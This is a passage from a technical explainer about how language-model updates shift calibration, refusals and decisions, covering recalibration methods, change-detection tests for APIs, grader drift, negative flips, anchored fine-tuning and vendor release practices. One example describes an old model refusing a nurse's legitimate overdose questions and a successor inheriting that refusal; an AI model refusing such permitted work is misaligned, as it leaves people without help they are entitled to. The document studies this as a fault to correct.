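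With 384 cases per version, the office would easily notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 82%, but it could miss a fall to 88%. Running both versions on the same letters makes smaller falls easier to detect, because the difference in accuracy depends only on the letters that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 letters are newly wrong and 20 are newly right. Accuracy has fallen by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √60 / 1,000, or 1.5 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 letters each and accuracy around 90%, the margin would be about 2.6 points, too wide to confirm the fall.

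If a model refuses all n harmful requests in a test, it could still answer up to about 3/n of such requests. A model that refuses all 100 test requests could therefore still have a failure rate of about 3%, so results for categories with only a few test items warrant caution.

### Mapping new scores to accuracies

If the ranking has held, the office can repair the scores with a formula fitted on the labeled items. In temperature scaling, a single fitted number, T, divides the raw score z of each option:

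p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With two options and T = 2, a probability of 98% becomes 87.5% and 90% becomes 75%, while 50% does not change. The method suits a model whose scores are too far from 50% in both directions. It cannot correct a model whose scores are all too high, because no value of T moves a score from one side of 50% to the other.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to convert a score s into a probability p:

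log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(s / (1 − s)) + b

The parameter a stretches or compresses the scale, and b moves all of it up or down. If a new moderation model multiplies the odds of every message by 99, as in the earlier example, setting a = 1 and b = −log 99 (about −4.6) restores the old scores. Platt scaling also works on stated confidence, where a customer has no raw scores to divide. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment first because their log-odds are infinite.

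Isotonic regression maps scores to accuracy without assuming a formula. It requires only that a higher score never maps to a lower accuracy, and it merges neighboring groups that break this rule. In the following example, the new model's answers at 80% confidence are right less often than those at 70%, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both an accuracy of (36 + 66) / 150 = 68%.

| New model's stated confidence | Labeled cases | Right | Accuracy | Isotonic estimate |
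|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 58% |
| 70% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 68% |
| 80% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 68% |
| 90% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 100 | 93 | 93% | 93% |

If answers are worth reviewing when their accuracy is below 90%, the office should now accept without review only those with a stated confidence of 95%. But the accuracy estimate for those answers is based on 100 cases and has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the office should label more letters at that confidence before relying on the new threshold.

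It should also test the map on letters that it did not use for fitting. The original scores in the table have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.056. After isotonic regression, the ECE on the same 500 letters is exactly zero, because each estimate is the accuracy of its group. Only a test on new letters can show how much of that improvement is real.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used two of these methods on four models. They fitted the corrections on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and ran their main experiments on a separate 1,000. For GPT-4o's token probabilities, the best temperature was 4.1, which would turn a 99% probability between two options into about 75%. The ECE after this correction was 0.046. The models also stated their confidence in ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost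 certain", and the researchers used isotonic regression to map each class to an accuracy. Before any correction, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and this kind of mapping cannot close that gap.

A formula that uses only the new score cannot restore the old order of items if the update changed it, or separate items that now have the same score, as in the earlier example of four messages scored for risk. Isotonic regression can even give different scores the same value, as it did with the answers at 70% and 80%.

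Using information about the letters along with the score can help correct errors that the score alone can't. If the new model is overconfident only on handwritten letters, the office can fit one map for handwritten letters and another for typed ones. A handwritten letter scored at 90% may then rank below a typed one scored at 80%. Each map needs its own labeled cases, so this works for a few large groups but not for dozens of small ones.

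### Thresholds written into a prompt

Some customers ask the model to apply the threshold itself, with an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than 80% confident". An update can change how the model applies that instruction. Kumaran and colleagues gave models thresholds from 0% to 100% and compared the resulting abstentions with the models' corrected token probabilities.

GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. On questions where its corrected confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time when the instructed threshold was only about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Gemma followed the instruction much better after the researchers reworded the prompt.

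These are different models rather than versions of one, so the differences may be larger than a typical update would cause. Still, a customer with such a prompt should treat the number in it as a setting to tune, and check with each new version how often the model abstains and how accurate its remaining answers are.

### When the traffic differs from the test set

A new threshold is reliable only for requests like those used to set it. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, a guardrail threshold that gave no false alarms in calibration flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies on new tasks and 35.9% of the other's. Each model's 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, so they were a weaker guide to new kinds of request than 192 unrelated replies would have been. In an earlier round of the study, where the test and calibration tasks shared templates, the calibrated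 threshold gave no false alarms on the test tasks.

A customer who splits one batch of similar requests into a fitting half and a testing half could get a falsely reassuring result. It is safer to hold back whole templates, document types or weeks of traffic for the test, and to repeat the test when a new kind of request arrives.

### Predicting which items get worse

Even a well-chosen threshold lets through some wrong answers to questions that the old version would have got right. A customer who could identify these questions could send them to a reviewer or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this idea on six updates of small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, math and programming.

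One study compared signals from a single model version, such as the new model's confidence, with signals that measure how much the old and new versions differ on an item. An example of the second kind is likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. The study checked whether each signal improved predictions that already used the new model's confidence.

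The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for easier math. On harder math and programming, comparisons between the old and new versions added useful information more often, but which comparison worked best depended on the update. Combining several comparisons rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

The predictions were also much weaker in realistic conditions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted regressions with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 in the five updates between closely related versions. But that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, which a customer without labels can't identify. On all questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The new model's confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, which probably explains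 much of the drop.

In three cases, Sheng and Lu simulated sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model. Sending back a random 10% would catch about 10% of the regressions.

| Update and test | Regressions caught using the new model's confidence | Regressions caught by comparing versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school math | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, short programs (MBPP) | 15.4% | 30.8% |
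| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, short programs (HumanEval) | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Catching regressions does not guarantee a net gain, because the old model also gets wrong some items the new one would have got right. Only the Gemma case produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of the test's 164 problems. The researchers also chose the signals after seeing the results. Since comparing versions means running the old model as well on every request, the experiment gives customers little reason to build such a system yet.

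### Detecting a change that nobody announced

None of this helps a customer who doesn't know that the model has changed. Rerunning the whole labeled set every day would reveal most of the important changes but could be expensive. Several cheaper tests check only whether a model's output still looks the same.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of replies to the same prompts. For a customer watching for change over time, these would be stored replies from an earlier date and new ones from today. The similarity of two replies is the share of positions at which they have the same character. If S is the average similarity of pairs of replies to the same prompt, the distance between the batches is

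distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new).

If the average similarity is 0.30 among old replies, 0.34 among new ones and 0.25 between old and new, the distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. To check whether chance could explain this, the customer shuffles all the replies into two random batches and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

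A version of the test that compares tokens instead of characters detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The alterations were watermarks and reductions in the numerical precision of the model's weights, and the smallest reduction was much harder to detect. Fine-tuning on code was detectable more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, which suggests that the test prompts don't need to resemble the training data.

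The researchers also compared Meta's published Llama weights with 31 commercial services that offered the models, and 11 of the services differed. Each test cost less than a dollar. But the distance between two services was only moderately related to their difference in accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.39). An alarm is therefore a reason to run the labeled test set, but it doesn't show that a threshold has failed. The test can also miss a shift, such as a new safety classifier that blocks only biology questions, because the continuations of most Wikipedia paragraphs would stay the same.

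Token probabilities make monitoring far cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. Hourly checks would cost an estimated $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. In experiments on open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

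Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect fixed, published weights to behave the same way every month. None affected OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers said they could not share details, and two did not reply, so most of the causes remain unknown.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for model changes that needs only the model's reply, not token probabilities. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those probabilities. The researchers set the model to choose the most probable token every time, which gives the same first token on most prompts. On a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny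 differences between runs decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

The researchers monitored 53 services this way for 23 days, using five such prompts where possible and sending each prompt three times a day. They found lasting changes in eight services. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The method did not work on two Amazon services that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

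Both tests are sensitive enough that new server software can trigger them, and neither shows what has changed. They also examine only the start of the reply, so they could miss a change that affects its length or ending. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, for customers who can run a trusted copy of an open model. It compares one reply from the provider with about 100 from the local copy and checks whether the provider's reply is equally likely to fall at any rank among them.

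### Telling a changed product from a changed grader

Many companies use a second model to grade their product's replies. When the average grade falls, either the product has become worse or the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set of up to 200 items that people have already graded. The grader regularly rescores these items alongside the live traffic. Because the items and the human grades stay fixed, any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human grades must come from the grader.

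A company that checks the gap every day with an ordinary statistical test will get many false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks. Li found that a commonly used test, repeated after every new anchor score, gave false alarms in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets that the grader has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor score updates it:

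new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (g₀ − g))

Here g is the latest gap between the grader and the human grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is a stake chosen using only earlier results. If the grader has not changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the bettor gains nothing on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the company checks the results. Five grading criteria with a bet in each direction make ten bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

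A similar process monitors the live grades and raises a product alarm if they fall. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the fall to the grader. Otherwise, it attributes the fall to the product.

Li tested the method by replacing one Gemini model with another as the grader. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five live items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 live items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on replies and 4 of 60 on summaries. Detection was slow, typically taking about 500 live items. The new grader was more lenient, so the switch could hardly have triggered an alarm about falling quality in the product.

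A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the live grades. The method reported the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies when it waited up to 300 items for the anchor alarm. But in half of those runs the product had also become worse, and the method is designed to report only the grader when both change. A company that gets this result still has to check its product after correcting the grader.

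The method can also miss a decline in the product. When only the product had become worse, it detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on assistant replies and 56 of 60 on summaries. A grader that changes on only one topic is also hard to detect, because the anchors cover all topics together. If the company's standards change, the old human grades become a poor reference and people have to grade the anchors again.

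### Customers without labels, token probabilities or the old model

Without labels, a customer can see that a new version gives 900 answers at 90% confidence instead of 600, or that it refuses twice as many requests. But the customer can't tell whether 90% of those answers are right or whether the extra refusals are justified. The customer can map the new scores onto the old scale, but this carries over any errors in the old calibration.

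A customer who can label only a few items should start with those on which the two versions disagree. If both versions give the same answer to a letter, both are right or both are wrong, so that letter doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree on 120 of 1,000 letters, labeling those 120 shows which version is more accurate on the set. Those labels don't show how accurate either version is, so the customer still needs labels from the top band to set a threshold.

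Customers who can't see token probabilities can apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the model's stated confidence, but they can't use temperature scaling or the cheapest form of monitoring. They also can't calculate most of the signals that Sheng and Lu tested, some of which require access to the model's internal activity. As a possible substitute, they can ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer, but this costs several times as much.

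Once the old model is gone, a customer can compare the new one only with stored output. If nobody stored two runs of the old version, it is hard to tell whether a small difference between the versions is a real shift or just noise. The customer also can't send risky items back to the old version. They can still recalibrate to accuracy, because that requires only the new model's scores and labeled outcomes.

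## Training and testing an update so that it changes only what was intended

The developer can act on an update earlier than customers can, because it controls the training and still has the old model. It can train the new model to keep the old one's correct answers, and compare the two models before release to find where they differ.

### Copying the old model where it was right

The idea began with image classifiers. Yan and colleagues added a second term to the usual training loss:

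loss = classification loss + [α + β × 1(old model right)] × distance

The distance measures how far the new model's raw scores for an image are from the old model's. The term 1(old model right) equals 1 for training images that the old model classified correctly and 0 for all others. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for a given distance is six times as large on images the old model got right as on images it got wrong. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one equally on all images, including those the old model got wrong. When β is above 0, the method is called focal distillation.

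The researchers trained the same kind of classifier twice on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photos. Without the extra term, 6.44% of test images were negative flips. Focal distillation cut this to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Giving more weight to the images the old model got right, without copying its scores, reduced negative flips only to 5.72%.

A simpler method mixes the weights of the two models:

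final weights = w × old weights + (1 − w) × updated weights

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) tests this method on text classifiers that received additional training data. On questions to a bank's virtual assistant, retraining from the original pre-trained model gave 3.0% negative flips, while starting from the old classifier gave 1.6%. Mixing the old and new weights afterwards reduced this to 0.8%, with accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 86.2% for full retraining. The developer can adjust the mix by changing w, without training again.

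Mixing works only when the updated model started from the old one, because averaging the weights of two separately trained models usually produces a poor classifier. It also did not help on news articles when the update added a new topic, and flips stayed at about 3.5%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses this case for images by protecting the old classes' score margins over other classes when new ones are added.

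### Compatibility adapters for language models

Companies often adapt a language model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the model's own weights stay fixed. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the company has to train a new adapter. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adds a second round of training. For each token of the training text, this round pulls the new adapter's probabilities toward those of the ordinary new model if the adapter predicts the token correctly, and toward those of the old model if it doesn't.

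The table shows some of the results on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It gives flips as a share of all items.

| Update and test | Accuracy, old model | Accuracy, ordinary update → MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary update → MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% → 79.5% | 10.3% → 6.1% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, HellaSwag | 32.4% | 69.8% → 69.9% | 2.5% → 2.3% |
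| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% → 77.9% | 3.1% → 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% → 50.7% | 5.9% → 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% → 27.0% | 2.0% → 2.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40% cut in negative flips, comes from the first row. Part of that cut comes from higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) suggests dividing the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate, which gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model would have avoided. For the Llama update, that share fell from 38% to 30%, a smaller improvement.

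Echterhoff and colleagues found that MUSCLE helps most when the old and new models are about equally accurate. The Phi 1.5 to 2 update on math is an exception, where MUSCLE reduced flips by 29% despite an accuracy gap of 18 points. A weak old model has little worth copying, and in the last row of the table, copying it lowered accuracy by 3 points. The researchers did not test updates that change how a model splits text into tokens, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

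They also tried pulling the new model toward the old one only where the old one was right, which is close to Yan and colleagues' rule. On a test of physical common sense, this cut flips by 20%, compared with 34% for their own rule. Their own rule sometimes copies the old model's mistakes, which they see as an advantage because users may have learned to cope with them.

Other methods avoid retraining. Cai and colleagues use the old model to select among several outputs from the new one, so the developer has to keep both models running. *Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes transplanting inner layers to restore abilities that a model lost in an update.

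### Declaring a region of intended change

Fewer negative flips do not tell a developer where the remaining changes are, and counting flips requires right answers. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a test that needs no right answers. Before training, the developer writes down which requests the update should affect, such as medical questions. It publishes a hash of this description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. After training, every changed decision outside the declared region counts as leakage:

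leakage = P(new decision ≠ old decision | request outside the region)

Any change outside the declared region counts as leakage, even an improvement. The developer has to declare the region in advance, because a region drawn around the changes afterwards would always show zero leakage. The region also has to cover only a small part of the traffic, since if it covered everything, no change could count as leakage. Regulators have begun to accept changes that developers declare in advance, and this test could supply evidence that an update stayed within its declaration.

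A limit on all changed decisions is no substitute, because it can reject an update for making the changes the developer intended. One of Usama and Qadir's updates had a declared region covering 8.9% of traffic and changed 23.7% of the decisions in it. Those changes alone make up 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on total change would reject the update even if it changed nothing outside the region.

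To run the test, the developer sends the same unlabeled requests to both models. Like Li's test for changed graders, it works as a series of bets, here that leakage is below a tolerance ε. The bettor picks a guess q below ε and updates the wealth, which again starts at 1, after each request outside the region:

- decision unchanged: wealth × (1 − q) / (1 − ε)
- decision changed: wealth × q / ε

If leakage is ε or more, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can certify the update as soon as the wealth reaches that level. With ε = 5% and q = 1%, each unchanged decision multiplies the wealth by 1.042 and each changed one multiplies it by 0.2. Two changes in 200 requests bring the wealth to about 140, which is enough to certify the update, while ten changes leave it below 0.001. Because nobody knows the best q in advance, the bettor divides the starting wealth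 among several values of q.

The simulations used a 2% tolerance and a nominal error rate of 5%. An ordinary confidence bound, recalculated after every five requests, wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, compared with 3.3% for the betting test.

### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir tried the test on about 34,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, treating the option letter the model chose as its decision. They first measured noise by rerunning the old model with requests batched differently. This changed 0.71% of decisions for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% for Llama-3.1-8B, so no test of this kind can certify leakage below those levels.

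They then fine-tuned both models for medical questions, for legal questions and for a company policy of filing science and technology news under "Business". The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with their remedy, anchoring. The intended gain is the increase in accuracy for the medical and legal updates, and in the share of articles filed under "Business" for the policy update.

| Model and update | Changed decisions inside the region, ordinary | Leakage, ordinary → anchored | Intended gain in points, ordinary → anchored |
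|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% → 3.3% | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% → 2.2% | 8.1 → 6.9 |
| Qwen, policy | 9.7% | 21.8% → 1.6% | 82.7 → 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% → 5.2% | 1.3 → 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% → 3.1% | 8.8 → 11.7 |
| Llama, policy | 7.6% | 30.5% → 2.7% | 83.1 → 83.9 |

Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by ordinary updates were inside the declared region, counting repeat runs. Average accuracy did not reveal this for the medical and legal updates. Qwen's medical update raised accuracy outside its region by 1.1 points, yet 9.9% of decisions there changed and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. The policy update's effects outside its region were easier to notice because accuracy there fell by 7 to 11 points.

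The policy figures partly reflect a flaw in the training data. The news questions always listed their options in the same order, so the model partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still about eleven times the noise.

Across 256 trained variants, leakage rose and fell with one measurement, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models outside the region (rank correlation 0.94). For one request it is

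KL = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new),

summed over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If g is the gap between the old model's two most probable options, the decision can change only when KL is at least g² / 2. A choice the old model made by 55% to 45% can flip at a divergence of 0.005, while one it made by 90% to 10% needs 0.32. The medical and legal updates accordingly changed more than half of the near-ties and fewer than 1 in 200 of the most clear-cut decisions. The policy update also overturned many confident ones.

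Reinforcement learning with GRPO leaked less than supervised fine-tuning in all eight matched comparisons, though its leakage still ranged from 5.0% to 27.3%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) cites other comparisons in which supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. But supervised fine-tuning gave better calibration in the two Amazon studies described earlier, so a developer may have to choose which problem to correct afterwards.

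### Anchoring to the old model's decisions

The older methods did poorly on this test. Focal distillation with a weight of 1 still leaked 4.2% to 7.5%. With a weight of 10 it passed, but the policy's intended gain fell from 83 points to 2.4 or less. Scaling the update down to a quarter, a form of weight mixing, reduced the same gain to between 36 and 45 points. Focal distillation compares the two models on the training examples, where the update is supposed to act, and weight mixing shrinks the whole update, so neither directly controls what happens on other requests.

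Anchoring does. It adds a penalty for diverging from the old model on unlabeled requests that resemble real traffic:

loss = task loss + β × average KL on the anchor requests

All six anchored updates passed at a tolerance of 5%, after 200 to 1,750 unlabeled requests outside the region. Llama's medical update needed the stronger setting, β = 10, which reduced its leakage to 2.5%. When Usama and Qadir retrained the updates and tested them on questions they had held back until the end, all six passed again. Anchoring also worked with GRPO in most runs and on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. It failed in most tests on Mistral-7B, and with full fine-tuning it worked only at a very small learning rate.

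Anchor requests have to share the format of the traffic they are meant to keep stable. Ordinary chat text did little to keep multiple-choice answers stable, while multiple-choice questions from unrelated sources worked nearly as well as the team's own. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on math changed 36% of a small Qwen model's short factual answers. Multiple-choice anchors reduced this only to 29%, but adding free-form anchors lowered it to 12%, and the model kept its gain in math.

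Anchoring can also reduce the gain an update was meant to produce. In a larger test on 6,277 medical questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while anchored fine-tuning raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. Llama's medical gain did not shrink. Anchoring removes useful side effects too, such as the 1.1-point gain on other subjects from Qwen's medical update. Some updates that passed the final test had medical gains too small to distinguish from zero, so a certificate of low leakage does not show that an update was worth making.

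### Where the test stops working

An update can have low average leakage and still change nearly all the answers to one group of requests. One anchored update, trained to replace 400 facts with false ones, had an average leakage of 5.3% on Qwen but changed about 90% of the answers about closely related subjects. Developers therefore have to test each group that matters to their users separately.

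Open-ended chat is a larger problem. Usama and Qadir used another model to judge whether each new response had substantively the same content as the old one. Processing requests in different groups changed the content of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, even though the models were unchanged. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51% of responses, and anchored updates changed 23% to 40%. Neither the updated models nor the unchanged ones passed at a tolerance of 5% or 10%.

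The updates were also small, with at most a few thousand training examples for one task. A new model version usually differs from its predecessor in far more ways, and its developer might have to declare a region that covers nearly all traffic. Leakage can also build up over successive updates. After four ordinary updates, Llama's decisions differed from the original on 41% of traffic outside all the declared regions, compared with 5.8% after four anchored updates. The guaranteed limit on leakage is the sum of the limits for each update, so at 5% each it reaches 100% after 20 updates.

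### Testing whether an update made things worse

Two other tests from 2026 check whether the new model is less accurate, regardless of where it changed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes DISCERN, which uses the fact that only disagreements between the models affect the difference in their accuracy. If two models disagree on 0.6% of requests, their accuracy can differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. DISCERN therefore approves an update without labels when the disagreement rate is below the tolerated drop in accuracy. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements until the result is clear.

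With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the harmless updates needed no labels. Those with too many disagreements for this shortcut needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labeling requests at random. But most of the updates were minor changes to small classifiers, and the typical harmless one changed fewer than 1 decision in 1,000. New versions of a language model change decisions far more often, so few would pass without labels. The guarantee fails if the company chooses what to label after seeing results, for example by labeling only answers that users complained about.

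In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) test each named slice of the traffic, such as a language or a type of document, and keep the old model unless every slice passes. They distinguish two release rules. The first releases a model unless the test detects harm, and the second releases it only if the test rules out harm beyond a set tolerance. In a simulation with 32 slices, one of them just past the tolerance, the first rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The first rule also has the flaw that noisier data make it easier to pass.

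The stricter rule needs a lot of data. In a trial with handwritten digits, it rejected every update, because there were only 35 to 37 test images per digit and the tolerance was 3 points. With the general-purpose statistical bound that the researchers used, a digit would need about 6,700 test images to pass, even if both models scored exactly the same on it.

| Test | Question | Labels needed | What can go unnoticed |
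|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Qadir | Did decisions change outside the declared region? | None | Whether the changes were good or bad |
| Balachandran (DISCERN) | Did average accuracy fall by more than the tolerance? | Some disagreements, or none | New errors offset by new right answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Did any slice get worse by more than its tolerance? | All test items | New errors offset within a slice |

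### Changed confidence behind unchanged answers

None of these experiments tested whether confidence kept its meaning. An update that only applied a temperature of 2 would have zero leakage, because every answer would stay the same, but it would lower a confidence of 90% between two options to 75%.

Anchoring probably limits such shifts in token probabilities, since it compares the models' whole distributions, but it does not eliminate them. A move from 90% to 85% between two options gives a divergence of about 0.011, which is within the range of the anchored adapters' averages (0.003 to 0.028). Such a move would take answers below a 90% threshold without changing them. Stated confidence is even less protected, because the model writes it at a different point in its reply.

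The leakage test could be extended to confidence, although Usama and Qadir did not try this. The insurance office could define a decision as the letter type together with the confidence band, such as "storm damage, 90% or above". If a letter's decision doesn't change, its answer stays in the same band and is still right or wrong as before, so only changed decisions can alter what the band means.

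Even a little leakage could make one band much less accurate. Suppose that 60 of every 100 letters are in the top band and 54 of those are right. If 5 right answers became wrong but stayed in the band, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%. In a band with only 10 letters, 9 of them right, the same 5 changes would cut accuracy from 90% to 40%. To guarantee that the top band loses no more than 1 point, leakage would have to stay below 0.6%, which is less than the noise in Usama and Qadir's measurements. The office would therefore have to label a sample of the changed letters, as DISCERN does. It should also set the edges of the bands between the round numbers that models tend to give, so that tiny shifts do not count as changes.

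Balachandran offers a version of DISCERN for scores, but only in theory. For a yes-or-no risk score, the Brier score can worsen by at most twice the average movement in the scores, and this limit can be calculated without labels. If the scores move by an average of half a percentage point (0.005), the Brier score rises by no more than 0.01. If they move by 10 points, the limit is 0.2, which is too loose to be useful. The slice-by-slice test works on any score with a fixed range, so a developer with labeled data could also run it on squared confidence errors.

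A test of refusals could record each decision as a full answer, a partial answer, a refusal by the model or a refusal by a classifier, with its category. Usama and Qadir ran a simpler check on 720 unsafe prompts. They counted partial refusals as refusals, so the check would miss a move from outright refusals to partial ones. The medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of decisions to refuse, compared with noise of 0.3% to 1.0%, and anchoring made no measurable difference.

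A fuller test would need a reliable way to sort replies into these types, and the sorting model's mistakes would add noise. It would also need separate samples of harmful and harmless requests. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the model could change its response to every harmful request and still have leakage of only 1%. The separate samples can be small. If no decisions change, the betting test can certify that leakage is at most 5% for one group after about 72 requests, or for five groups after about 104 requests each.

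### When the old model was wrong

These methods preserve the old model's faults as well as its strengths. If the old model's answers at 90% confidence are right only 82% of the time, a perfectly anchored successor will be just as overconfident. If the old model refuses a nurse's questions about overdoses, so will the successor. Rewarding calibrated confidence could correct the overconfidence, but it would change the model's confidence on every subject. The developer would then have to declare all traffic as the region of change, which would make the certificate worthless.

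Training the new model to copy the old one mainly where the old one was right avoids some of this, but it requires labels. It also works poorly for overconfidence, because a single right answer can't show that a model is overconfident.

If a model is known to be overconfident, correcting it is usually better than preserving the fault, provided that customers learn of the correction before the switch. There is a reasonable case for preserving it, because a customer who has found that answers marked "90%" are right 82% of the time may have set a threshold that allows for the difference, and a correction would make that threshold wrong. But the customer can reset the threshold once, while an uncorrected fault misleads every new user who takes the number at face value.

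A developer could make the correction and still keep the test by declaring what kind of change it will make, as well as the region where it will make it. For example, it could promise that confidence scores will change everywhere but that answers will change on at most 5% of requests, and then publish a map from old scores to new ones. It might also recalibrate the old model's probabilities on labeled data first and anchor the new model to the corrected values. None of the experiments described here tested either approach.

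*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses a similar compromise for models that answer questions about images. Its method teaches a finished model to abstain when a question has no answer, and sets the abstention threshold by how many originally correct answers the model would lose. A developer who wants to remove mistaken refusals could do the reverse by letting the new model answer more of the harmless requests that the old one refused, while limiting how many harmful requests it newly answers.

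## Release practices and how far each one protects users

Customers usually get only a model name, a retirement date and some release notes, even if the developer knows exactly what an update changed. This information determines whether the insurance office has a chance to reset its threshold before a new model starts sorting letters.

### What a dated snapshot fixes

A dated snapshot protects customers when an alias moves to a different model. For example, OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` on October 7, 2026, and in the same notice recommended its GPT-6 models for production. Customers who request `gpt-5-2025-08-07` avoid such moves but stay on an older model.

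The other companies' names are less explicit. Anthropic lists its newer models under undated names, such as `claude-opus-5`. In its guide to Gemini models, Google wrote that "stable" models "usually don't change" and gave `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name. On October 8, 2026, less than five months after that model's release, Google announced that requests for it now went to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which was eight weeks old, went to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Google had not warned of either change in its release notes. A customer's software would have kept working, but its thresholds would have been set for the previous model.

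The same model name can also refer to different models on different services. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both rerouted models as supported there.

Even when a model name always refers to the same weights, the company can change the rest of the service. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's safety classifiers twice without renaming the model, and none of the three companies promises to keep classifiers fixed on its pages about model names and retirement. System prompts are less of a problem for software that uses the API, because the customer writes them, but the company writes the ones for its chatbot's website and can change them at any time.

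The software that serves a model can change too. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, both released months earlier, now carries a watermark. Text watermarks usually change a model's word choices slightly, and Gao and colleagues counted them among the alterations their test could detect. The effect on stated confidence is probably small, but a customer would have to measure it. In October, Anthropic released an API version that rejects the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. Customers who used that setting to keep scores steady may see noisier scores after they upgrade, even with the same model.

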